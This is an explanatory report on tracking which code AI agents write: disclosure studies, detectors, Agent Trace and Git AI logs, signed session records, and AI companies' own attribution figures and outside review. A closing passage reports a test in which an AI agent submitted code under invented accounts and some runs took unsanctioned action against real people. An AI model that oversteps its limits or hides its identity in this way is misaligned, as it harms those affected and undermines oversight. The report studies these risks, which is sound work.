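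An automatic label can make the AI's part look larger than it was. In *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) searched 14,785 repositories for mentions of ChatGPT and Copilot in commit messages, code comments and documentation. They checked the results by hand and kept 1,292 mentions in which developers acknowledged using the tools or discussed rules for them. These came from 156 repositories, about 1% of the sample, and 1,000 of the mentions came from one project, the web interface of the cryptocurrency exchange PancakeSwap. Its developers had Copilot write pull request descriptions and then reused the text, including the words "Generated by Copilot", as commit messages. The label in those commits is therefore not evidence that Copilot wrote any of the code.

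Xiao and colleagues collected their data in February 2024, before coding agents were common, and covered only two tools, so their 1% figure is mainly of historical interest. The remaining mentions are few but often more informative than a tag. One developer pasted the prompt into a comment above the code it had produced. Another disabled some of Copilot's code and warned colleagues that it might treat the z axis as "up". In nine cases, developers recorded that they were fixing a bug in AI-generated code.

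Missing labels are a bigger problem for anyone counting AI-written code. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of AI agents. They found 850,157 commits with a trace of Anthropic's agent Claude Code in data up to autumn 2025. Searching only for commits by the agent's own account, as many earlier studies did, would have found 28,154, or 3.3%. Most of the others had a trace in the commit message.

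Even a search of commit messages misses some agents almost entirely. A separate dataset has 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's agent Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 of its commits. They attribute the difference to squash merging, in which a maintainer combines the commits in a pull request into one new commit and the original labels disappear. PancakeSwap's labels survived because the developers copied the pull request text into the final message. The code editor Cursor left configuration files in 28,909 projects in an earlier snapshot but no identifiable commits.

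### How many contributions carry a declaration

In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) tested whether people disclose AI use when a project asks. They searched pull requests from eight established scientific Python projects whose pull request forms all ask about AI use, after removing the form's own wording. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from January to September 2026 disclosed AI use. The median was 0.43% in 11 quantum computing projects, only three of which ask.

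Asking for disclosure may well help, but projects varied more within each group than between the two, so other differences between projects could account for much of the gap. One person can also account for most of a project's disclosures. In one project, half of the commits from 2026 carried a disclosure, and one maintainer had written 1,107 of its 1,145 disclosing commits.

The same researchers surveyed people who use quantum software. Of the 917 who answered a question about AI use, 715 said they used AI for quantum tasks. Those tasks include reading papers, and the respondents may not be the people who sent the pull requests. Even so, it is hard to believe that such a community used AI for fewer than one pull request in 200.

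*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) analysed 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories and found that 95.2% mentioned an AI tool. Kraishan collected the commits by searching for the tools' names, so this figure does not measure how many commits involved AI. In 29.5% of the sample, the commit message credited AI with writing the code or helping with it. Another 64.8% only named a tool. Kraishan interprets this gap as strategic vagueness about AI's role, but many of the messages that only name a tool, such as "Adding Copilot support", may describe a feature of the software rather than how the developer wrote it.

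Explicit credit also depended heavily on the tool. Of the commits that named Claude, 80.5% credited it explicitly, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Kraishan attributes this to different cultures among the tools' users. Tags that tools add automatically seem a simpler explanation. They would also help explain why explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40% in late 2025, after Claude Code arrived.

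Kraishan's most useful result concerns the objection that Babka raised in the kernel debate, that a disclosure rule punishes honest contributors with stricter reviews. Kraishan could link 3,239 commits to pull requests, and compared those that credited AI explicitly with those that merely named a tool:

| | AI credited (311) | Tool only named (2,897) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of comments | 3.68 | 3.05 |
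| Share of comments asking a question | 38% | 31% |
| Average number of formal reviews | 1.69 | 1.45 |

The difference in formal reviews was not statistically significant, and the tone of the comments was close to neutral in both groups. On these figures, the penalty for declaring AI help is small. But the sample did not include commits with hidden AI help, so contributors cannot use it to compare declaring that help with hiding it. The projects are also unlike the kernel. Kraishan describes excluding repositories with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, but the sample table shows that 92.8% of the commits came from such repositories.

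### Judging from the code itself

If contributors don't say whether they used AI, a detector may still be able to identify AI-written code. A detector is a statistical classifier that learns from code of known origin, then scores new code. The user picks a threshold and treats any code that scores above it as AI-written.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, built a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. Their human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable coding models existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. Because the two functions in each pair did the same job, the classifier had to learn differences in style. In tests it achieved an AUC of 0.964, which means it would score a randomly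 chosen AI function higher than a randomly chosen human one 96.4% of the time.

They then applied it to 31 million functions on GitHub and estimated that AI had written 30.1% of those contributed by US developers in December 2024. The estimates for other countries ranged from 24.3% in Germany to 11.7% in China.

The good test score applies to code like the training examples. The researchers set aside a fifth of the examples for the test, so its AI code came from the same three OpenAI models as the rest (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini). They also kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, which removed much of the code of mixed authorship. A reviewer in 2029 would face code from later models and code that people and AI systems had edited in turn.

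Detectors do much worse in those conditions. *AICD Bench* (2026) tested a range of them on two million examples, with code from 77 models in nine programming languages. Performance was "far below practical usability", particularly on unfamiliar languages and kinds of software, on code of mixed origin and on code altered to evade detection. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven detectors designed for prose and found that they worked poorly on code.

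*From Tokens to Files* (2026) gives two reasons why AI-written code is hard to detect in a file that also contains human-written code. Suppose Vogt writes 180 lines of a file and a model writes 20. A score for the whole file averages over all 200 lines, so it mostly reflects hers. The model's 20 lines are also weaker evidence than 20 lines from a file it wrote alone, because its input included her code and it copied her naming and layout.

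The paper's own detector avoids the averaging by scoring each small piece of code separately. It compares the probabilities that two versions of one language model assign to the piece, one version trained further on machine-written code and the other on human-written code. The detector still performed noticeably worse on outside test sets until the researchers adapted it to them. They attribute this to the limited range of the training data, not the design. Whatever the cause, someone would have to keep retraining the detector as new models came out.

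### Classifier estimates and declared shares

The available figures measure different things, but they all put declared use well below what the classifier found:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions by US developers that the classifier attributes to AI | December 2024 | 30.1% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits with an AI label, in projects that have at least one | March 2026 | 6.7% |
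| Li and colleagues | Pull requests with a disclosure, median of eight projects that ask | January–September 2026 | 4.56% |
| Li and colleagues | Commits with a disclosure, same eight projects | January–September 2026 | 1.54% |

These numbers can't be divided to give the share of AI use that goes undeclared, because commits and functions are different units and the figures cover different projects. But the declared shares all date from more than a year after the classifier's estimate, and AI use grew in between. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by the first half of 2025. A follow-up on newer projects, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found a rate more than twice as high and strong signs that this was still an undercount. Even the kernel, which has a formal rule, had a declared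 share of only about 10%. Most AI-written code in open-source projects probably carries no declaration, though the exact share is not yet known.

### Why a good estimate cannot settle one case

A detector can be useful for estimating how much of a large body of code AI wrote, yet too unreliable to tell an investigator whether AI wrote a particular commit, such as Vogt's. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of AI-written commits and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. In a project with 10,000 commits, 3,000 of them written by AI, it would flag 2,700 AI commits and 700 human ones. The total of 3,400 is 34% of all commits, close to the true share of 30%, but about one in five of the flagged commits is human-written.

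That is too high, but Daniotti and colleagues use a formula that corrects for it. If *d* is the share flagged, *t* the rate of correct flags on AI code and *f* the rate of false flags on human code, then

AI share = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30

The estimate is exactly right even though the detector misjudged 1,000 commits, because the formula uses only the expected number of mistakes and doesn't depend on which commits were misjudged. If Vogt's commit is among the 3,400 flagged, the chance that she wrote it herself is 700 in 3,400, or about 21%.

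That chance also depends on how many of the project's other commits AI wrote. In a second project of the same size, AI wrote only 500 commits. The detector flags 450 of those and 950 human ones, and the formula again gives the correct AI share, 5%. But 68% of the flagged commits are human, so a commit that is probably AI-written in the first project would probably be human-written in the second, even with the same score.

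A stricter threshold would make the flags more reliable. If the detector flagged only 1% of human-written commits and still caught 60% of AI-written ones, about 96% of its flags would be correct in the first project and 76% in the second. But it would miss the other 40% of AI-written commits, so the absence of a flag would be weak evidence that a person wrote the commit.

These calculations assume that the error rates are known. If developers switch to a newer model and the original detector catches only 60% of its work while still wrongly flagging 10% of human commits, it will flag 2,500 commits in the first project. With the old rates, the formula then gives an AI share of about 19% instead of the true 30%, so even the population estimate is wrong. Checking the rates requires a sample of recent commits whose origin somebody recorded at the time.

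## Line-by-line records of AI-written code

Software can log which lines a coding agent writes as it writes them, so nobody has to estimate this later. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, proposed a format for these logs called Agent Trace in January 2026. Git AI, an open-source tool that now belongs to OpenAI, creates these logs. Both provide much more detail than a commit trailer.

Suppose Lena Vogt contributes to an open-source payments library on GitHub. Payments fail when the connection drops, and she asks her coding agent, DraftAgent, to fix this. The agent adds 40 lines to payments.py, at lines 101 to 140, which retry a failed payment up to five times. Vogt rewrites ten of them, lines 121 to 130, to improve the error messages. Neither of them notices that the customer pays twice if the bank received the first request and only its reply was lost.

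### An Agent Trace record, field by field

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) defines a trace record, a small block of structured text. This one describes the agent's 40 lines before Vogt edited them (the values are invented and the identifiers shortened):

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "550e84",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-10T14:30:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "7c1e40" },
  "tool": { "name": "draftagent", "version": "3.1" },
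  "files": [ {
    "path": "payments.py",
    "conversations": [ {
      "url": "(link to the session)",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/draftmodel-2" },
      "ranges": [ { "start_line": 101, "end_line": 140,
                    "content_hash": "murmur3:5b0c92e1" } ]
    } ]
  } ]
}
```

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| revision | The commit in which the line numbers are correct |
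| path | The file, relative to the top of the repository |
| url | A link to the conversation that produced the code |
| contributor type | "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown" |
| model_id | The model's provider and name |
| start_line, end_line | The first and last line of the passage |
| content_hash | A short code computed from the passage, for finding it again if it moves |

To look up a line, a reviewer uses Git's "blame" command, which finds the commit that last changed it. The reviewer then opens the trace for that commit and finds the range that includes the line.

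Most of these fields are optional, and the top level requires only the format version, an identifier, a time and the list of files. The specification's smallest valid example records that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, with no commit, model or conversation. Such a record is nearly useless once somebody inserts a line near the top of the file, because nobody can tell which version the line numbers refer to. The format is also visibly unfinished. Its formal rules require a two-part version number, such as "1.0", but the specification's own examples use "0.1.0".

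The "mixed" type covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, which are very different cases for a reviewer. In the water regulator's rule, a sentence would be labelled "mixed" whether a lawyer changed the model's "detecting" to "confirming" or the model made the same change to the lawyer's wording.

The content hash in Cursor's examples uses MurmurHash3, a fast way for programs to find matching data. It can help a reviewer find code that has moved, but unlike a cryptographic hash, it can't prove the code is unchanged.

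Cursor says Agent Trace does not cover legal ownership, training data or the quality of AI contributions. A trace could therefore help kernel developers find a model's code after a copyright ruling, but not determine whether any of that code infringed. The specification also lets implementers store the records in local files, Git notes, a database "or anything else", so a project could follow the format and still lose every record when a contributor replaces a laptop.

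### How Git AI follows the agent's edits

Git AI relies on hooks rather than detectors, which its developers reject altogether. Hooks are commands that a coding agent runs automatically before and after it uses a tool. When DraftAgent edits a file, the hook reports to Git AI which agent and model made the edit and which lines changed. Git AI saves this as a checkpoint, a small record of what changed since the previous one. It marks as human any changes that Vogt makes between the agent's edits.

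When Vogt commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into one log and attaches it to the commit as a Git note. In simplified form, hers would look like this:

```
payments.py
  session_1 101-120,131-140
---
agent: DraftAgent    model: draftmodel-2
human author: Lena Vogt <lena@example.org>
lines added: 40    accepted: 30    overridden: 10
messages: (link to the session)
```

A Git note is text that Git stores separately and links to a commit by the commit's identifier. Adding one does not change the commit, so the visible history stays tidy and a tool can add or correct notes later. For the same reason, a signature on the commit does not protect the note. A person with write access to the repository could use Git's notes command to remove a note after an incident.

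Git also doesn't copy notes with the code by default. Git AI sends and fetches them automatically, but a reviewer who makes an ordinary copy of the repository gets the commits without the notes. Patches emailed to Linux kernel maintainers would lose the notes too, because applying a patch creates a new commit.

Git AI stores the conversation outside Git. According to the project's description, Git AI's *git-ai*, this keeps repositories small and free of sensitive information and leaves users in control of their data. If an agent printed a password during the session and the log were in the repository, everyone who copied the code would also get the password, and removing it would mean rewriting the history. For someone working alone, Git AI keeps the log in a database on their computer. Teams can use Git AI's cloud service or their own server, with access controls and automatic removal of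 secrets.

The line record can therefore remain after the conversation it links to is gone. Even if the conversation still exists, a reviewer may not be able to open it. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript on the company's platform. An investigator who wanted to know what Vogt had asked for would have to get the transcript from Vogt.

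### From prompt to merged commit

The record can go wrong as soon as the agent writes its 40 lines. Git AI has to recognise the names of the agent's editing tools, and the agents' makers change those names. Its changelog describes new tool names in GitHub Copilot's command-line program, the Codex desktop app and Cursor, each of which "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI's developers added support for them. Vogt could also copy the code from a chatbot in her browser and paste it into the file. No hook would run, so Git AI would treat the lines as hers.

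Her ten edited lines are a harder case for Agent Trace than for Git AI. Git AI removes them from the agent's ranges, as the note shows. Under Agent Trace, one tool might label all 40 lines "mixed", and another might split them into three ranges labelled "ai", "mixed" and "ai". Both records would be valid, but the count of purely AI-written lines would be zero in the first and 30 in the second.

Neither line record keeps the agent's original version of those ten lines. The note records only how many lines were overridden. The reviewer needs the session log to find out whether Vogt only reworded the error messages or also deleted a warning about double payments.

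Vogt then adds a second commit with tests, and the maintainer, Omar Said, squashes the two into one when he merges them. The squashed commit has a new identifier, but an Agent Trace record still has the old one, so a reviewer who runs "blame" on the official version gets a commit that has no trace. Cursor has not chosen a method for handling this and expects tools to differ. The problem is smaller in Jujutsu, another version-control system that Agent Trace supports, because its change identifiers stay the same when someone amends a commit or rebases it (replays it on top of newer code).

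After a squash, Git AI merges the old notes into a note for the new commit. But if Said squashes with the button on GitHub's website, the squash happens on a server where Vogt's copy of Git AI is not running, so the project needs an automated job to carry the notes over. According to the changelog, several teams lost notes, or found them on the wrong commits, after squash merges, rebases and contributions from forks (separate copies of a repository). The developers fixed those cases. After tracing further losses to heavy load, they rewrote the whole mechanism, and they now test it with random sequences of history changes.

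Six months later, Said cuts the 40 lines out of payments.py and pastes them into a new file, retry.py. An ordinary "blame" now attributes them all to Said. Git AI's rules would count them as human, since a person put them there. If Said had told his own agent to move them, they would count as that agent's work, with a link to a session about tidying files. Git AI lists even Git's own command for moving files as a known gap. One of its functions used to check for copied code, but Git AI removed that feature because it left some lines with no data.

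Agent Trace's content hash is meant for this situation. A tool could compute the hash of every 40-line passage in the new file and look for a match. It would find one only if the recorded hash covered Vogt's edits and nobody had changed the lines since. If Said or a formatting program indented the code to fit its new surroundings, the hash would no longer match.

An investigator can still find the origin by hand, because the squashed commit keeps its note. If they notice that Said only moved the code, they can run "blame" on the version before the move. This works for checking one suspicious function, but an automatic count of AI-written code across the library would miss these lines.

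### What signatures and public logs add

Git AI's notes and Agent Trace's records help people who trust whoever made them. An outsider, such as a bank that lost money to double payments, may want a record that neither Vogt nor Said could have altered later.

In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common format for signed session logs. They submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Each record contains the user's messages, the model's replies, each tool call and its result, any visible reasoning, and system events such as the start of the session.

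The draft's first goal is to ensure that a record offered as evidence matches the actual conversation. A signature alone can't do this, because a person can edit a log before signing it. The draft therefore also aims to use remote attestation, in which a computer produces signed evidence about the software it is running, which could show that an unmodified recording program made the log. The signature would also be stronger evidence if it came from the company that ran the model, which has less reason than Vogt to protect her.

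A record can be valid and still contain little information. An early working copy of *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) draws on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents. Cursor's logs had no times, session identifiers or model names, and Codex's reasoning was sometimes available only in encrypted form. The format had to accept logs from all five agents, so many of its fields are optional. It also has a section for line ranges that closely resembles Agent Trace, but in February no program could yet produce that section. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele warn that even readable reasoning may differ from the reasoning that led to the agent's actions.

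in-toto is an older system for signed statements about how people and machines made a piece of software. An in-toto attestation identifies a file by its cryptographic hash and makes a claim of a stated type about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines one such type for builds, the step that turns source code into an installable package. Its provenance statement gives the build service, the source commit and the settings. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, already displays these statements for packages that supply them.

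With SLSA provenance, the bank could check that the package it installed came from Said's merged commit and not from an attacker's altered copy. But the build starts after the code exists, so the provenance statement looks the same whether Vogt or DraftAgent wrote the code. SLSA's source track covers repository controls, such as review by a second person. In principle, somebody could also define an in-toto claim for agent sessions.

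SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) deals with statements that their issuers might later want to hide or replace. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) compare it to notarisation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. The issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks it against a registration policy and adds it to a log that allows additions but no deletions. The service returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log includes the statement. Anyone with the service's public key can check it without contacting the service. The web already uses a similar system, Certificate Transparency, for the certificates that identify websites.

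According to the architecture, transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers", but it makes them accountable for what they register because they can't secretly replace one statement with another.

| Record | What an outsider can check | What a dishonest submitter could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Signed session log | The holder of a particular key signed exactly this log | Entries deleted before signing, other sessions, work in another tool |
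| in-toto attestation with SLSA build provenance | The build service states that this package came from this commit | How anyone wrote the code in the commit |
| SCITT receipt | The log includes this signed statement | Anything the issuer never registered |

Suppose DraftAgent had warned Vogt about double payments in her first session and she had ignored the warning. She could delete that session, run a second one that produces the same code without the warning, then sign and register the new log. The signature and the receipt would both be valid. If DraftAgent's maker registered a hash of every session when it closed, two sessions would be registered for that afternoon, and a reviewer could ask for the missing one. Vogt could avoid this check by using a different agent under a private account. An outsider can therefore verify, at best, that the records on file are genuine, but not that they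 are complete.

### Secrets, storage and who holds the logs

Session logs collect sensitive material because agents read many files. While looking for the cause of a failed payment, DraftAgent might open a settings file with the bank's access key, or a test file with real customers' names, and the log would include whatever it read. whogitit, another tool for tracking AI-written code, searches for such material with a list of patterns and replaces what it finds. It then records in its own audit log that it removed, for example, three access keys, so a reviewer can see that something is missing and roughly what it was. Patterns work well for keys, which have a recognisable format, but less well for a customer's complaint in ordinary prose.

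Redaction conflicts with signing. If Vogt removes one entry from a log that was signed as a whole, the signature fails, and the reviewer can't tell whether she removed a customer's name or the agent's warning. A related IETF proposal, *vCon Agent Session*, would place agent logs inside an existing format for recorded conversations that has rules for consent and redaction. Slides on the proposal give the example of removing one reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the trace. Logs that allow no deletions make the problem worse, so a careful project would register only a hash of the session in such a log and keep the text where it can be deleted.

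Storage is a smaller problem. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes recording the prompts, a version of the responses and the AI's role with each commit. In its example, an agent changes the space below a title from 10 to 12 pixels. The agent read 49,283 input tokens (pieces of text), plus a much larger number from a cache, and wrote 2,979. The proposal would keep only two short prompts and two one-sentence replies, which would take little space but omit most of what the agent read. Even small records can strain Git. The tool whogitit rejects any note above four megabytes, and Git AI's developers found that in repositories with about 1,000 commits an hour, some users' notes never reached the shared copy.

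Companies may also delete logs long before anyone needs them. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele list the minimum retention periods in existing rules, including six months under the EU's AI Act and 12 months under the payment-card industry's security standard. If the double payments are discovered after three years, a company could have met both minimums and no longer have the logs.

The companies that sell coding agents control much of this evidence. They decide what the logs contain, and Agent Trace's sample records link to conversations on Cursor's servers. Git AI began as an independent tool that worked with agents from many companies. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired its founders to build tools that show businesses how well agents perform and what the businesses get for their spending. In November, OpenAI announced that it would also buy Pierre, the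 company behind the Code Storage service. A reviewer comparing the faults of Codex and Claude Code would now depend on a tool owned by OpenAI, which makes Codex. None of this shows that OpenAI would mistreat the records. Git AI's code is open, its notes use a published format, and a team can keep session logs on its own server.

### Who uses these formats

Agent Trace was still at version 0.1.0, and labelled a request for comments, in late November 2026. In April, the consulting firm Thoughtworks (2026) put it in the "Assess" category of its technology guide, meaning that it suggests teams look into it, and saw early signs of adoption. Thoughtworks named the coding agents Cline and OpenCode as supporters and Git AI as an implementation, although Git AI's notes follow its own standard.

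Git AI seems to have the most users of the new tools. The company claims in *Track AI Code all the way to production* that hundreds of engineering teams use it, many of them at the hundred largest US companies. Its marketing is mostly about cost and productivity, so many of these teams probably keep the records to measure what they get from AI, and may see little reason to preserve them once they have the totals.

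The signed session log is further from routine use. It is an individual proposal, not an IETF standard, and such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. A second version came out on 31 August 2026, and a few other proposals build on it. SCITT is more mature. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists the architecture as a Proposed Standard from June 2026, with a companion specification for its software interfaces awaiting publication. But SCITT is a general system for statements about software, so a project would still have to decide to register its AI sessions.

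### Who typed a line and who chose the design

Even if all the tools worked and every record survived, the bank's investigator would learn only that DraftAgent wrote the code that resends a payment and that Vogt wrote the error messages. The records would not show who made the costly decision to retry payments automatically instead of having the library check with the bank or ask the customer.

Vogt might have written, "Retry failed payments up to five times," in which case she chose the design and the agent carried it out. If she wrote, "Payments fail when the connection drops, please fix this," the agent chose the design. Or the agent might have offered her two designs, and she picked retrying because it was less work. All three conversations could produce the same 40 lines and the same note, which credits 30 lines to the agent and ten to Vogt.

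Conversely, if the agent suggested a design in the chat and Vogt typed the code herself, the line record would credit only her.

Git AI's developers offer a partial answer, a command that lets a programmer ask an agent about the session behind a piece of code. In their example, someone asks why the tool does not use a standard software kit to send its usage data. An agent that sees only the code describes how the files fit together, while one with the transcript explains that Aidan, one of the developers, had said that sending data must not delay the program's exit. The transcript is useful here because the reason was nowhere in the code. But the agent also says "we came up with a pattern" that saves the data first and sends it later. Aidan set the requirement, but a reviewer would have to read the transcript itself to find out whether he or the agent thought of the solution.

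In the example with the title, the prompts show more clearly who decided what. The user asked for a small space and then a larger one, and the agent chose 12 pixels. Few people will care about the exact spacing, but an agent working on a payments library may choose the number of retries in the same way.

Stetsenko (2026) calls the reasoning behind code "Decision Shadows" when commits don't preserve it, and argues that these small losses add up to software that works but that nobody can explain. A session log can recover some of that reasoning, but only for points that came up in the session. If neither Vogt nor DraftAgent mentioned double payments, the investigator will find no decision about them in the log.

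## How AI companies account for AI work on their own code and rules

Companies that make coding agents also use them on their own code. Since they run both the models and the repositories, they could keep fuller records than anyone else, but they mostly publish totals. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) applies the figure to Claude's own code, a narrower category than everything the company's engineers work on.

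Investors can sue over false statements in a securities filing, so the figure deserves more weight than one in a blog post. But no regulator vouches for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the usual notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the prospectus's accuracy. Anthropic also has a reason to want a high number. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds its own successors.

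### One week's work under five counting rules

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had been giving a figure of 90% or more, which a footnote says included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. The footnote adds that the attribution system has gaps and that ordinary code generators produced some of the remaining lines. People may therefore have written well under 20% of the merged lines.

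"Code contributions" might mean only merged lines, or it might also include scripts. If scripts count, Claude's share would have been about 90% in May too, so the two figures don't establish that it rose by ten points between May and September.

A hypothetical week at an AI company shows how much the counting rule matters. A coding agent writes a 1,600-line feature, which enters the codebase in two commits, and 2,000 lines of experiment scripts that nobody merges. Engineers make eight small commits containing 200 lines from a code generator and 200 lines they wrote in an editor with code completion. The lines written in the editor contain 8,000 characters, of which the engineers typed 5,000 and accepted 3,000 as suggestions.

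| Counting rule | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines | 1,600 / 2,000 | 80% |
| Merged lines, without generated code | 1,600 / 1,800 | 89% |
| All lines, including scripts | 3,600 / 4,000 | 90% |
| Commits | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| Characters typed or accepted in the editor | 3,000 / 8,000 | 38% |

The first and third rows differ by as much as Anthropic's two figures, even though they describe the same work. The commit count is low only because the agent's commits are large. If the agent had split the same feature into 30 commits, its share of commits would be 79%.

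Google used the character rule in 2024 to report on code completion. The rule works for a tool that completes a programmer's lines, but it counts none of the agent's 1,600 lines because nobody typed them or accepted them as suggestions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from November, covers outputs that include lines of code changed and research experiments. Lines changed is a volume rather than a share, so it would be the same in the invented week whether the agent or the engineers had written the feature. Anthropic also publishes a volume. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's volumes can't be compared with Anthropic's 90%, and neither company's figures identify the origin of a particular line, as line-level logging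 tools try to do.

### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The word "led" needs explaining, and Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

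Claude did this work under human supervision, so "led" does not mean it worked alone. *When AI builds itself* distinguishes three kinds of assignment: a specified task for an engineer, such as repairing an export button; a goal for an engineer, such as finding out why a network slows down under load; and deciding what the team should build next quarter, which the most senior people do. According to the essay, Claude can work out the method when a person supplies the goal, but remains much weaker at choosing goals. The 26% is therefore probably mostly work in which Claude chose the approach to a problem that somebody had given it.

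A rating of who led the work comes closer than a line count to showing who made the decisions. In the payments example, the line record was the same whether Vogt or the agent chose the design, but a rating of who led would distinguish the two cases. It also helps explain the gap between 26% and 90%. The two figures cover different kinds of work, so subtracting one from the other is not meaningful, but together they suggest that people still directed much of the work for which they typed hardly any code.

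The raters, however, were Anthropic's own models. An experiment in *When AI builds itself* illustrates how sensitive such ratings can be. Anthropic took 129 moments from stored research sessions at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the Mythos Preview model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The drop shows that the judge did not simply favour other Claude models, but also that the result depended largely on which moments Anthropic chose. An estimate of who led will similarly depend on whether the raters weight work by hours, number of tasks or importance.

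OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to the post, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The policy is clear, but a reviewer would still need a record of a particular decision to know whether a person made it or accepted an agent's recommendation.

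### Who checks the code

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that led to incidents on claude.ai.

Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code grows, and expects people eventually to stop writing code and only review it. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors. The engineer overseeing the work thought it would have taken a person four years. If that engineer had spent eight hours every working day that month just reading the fixes, they would have had about 13 minutes for each. Putting the engineer's name on the work would identify who was answerable for it, but not how closely anyone had read it.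 Anthropic's research on its own workforce also found that some employees worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude's output.

*When AI builds itself* does not state what share of changes a person reads before they are merged, how long the company keeps the sessions behind production code, or whether each merged change has a named human owner. Claude may write a change, review it, and then judge whether the session went well, a judgment Anthropic uses to measure success rates. Without a separate record of what people did at each step, a later reviewer could mistake three contributions by related models for independent checks.

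### What outsiders can check

The closest outside look so far comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave it extensive access but kept the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

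The arrangement let METR disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights. METR also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another reviewer with the same files might have reached a different view, and the public can't tell which view is better.

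Access affected METR's findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but disagreed about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also considered the survey too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion.

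Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor measures such as the 26% figure. If they could also draw their own sample of sessions and rate who led each one, the estimate would no longer depend only on Claude's assessment of its own role.

### What stored transcripts can establish

An author field does not prove identity. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent submitted code with the help of invented accounts. The test took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI ran the same task 122 times with several models, and according to its *Incident Report*, ten of those runs involved unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

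The transcripts also let investigators test explanations of a model's conduct. During a long task, a summary periodically replaces the model's earlier history so that the work can continue. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such summaries for points just before key events, changed the information in them and let the model carry on, while another program simulated the results of its actions. They also asked the model direct questions about its situation from the same starting point. They could then see which facts would have changed its conduct, which no one could learn from a list of authors and approvers.

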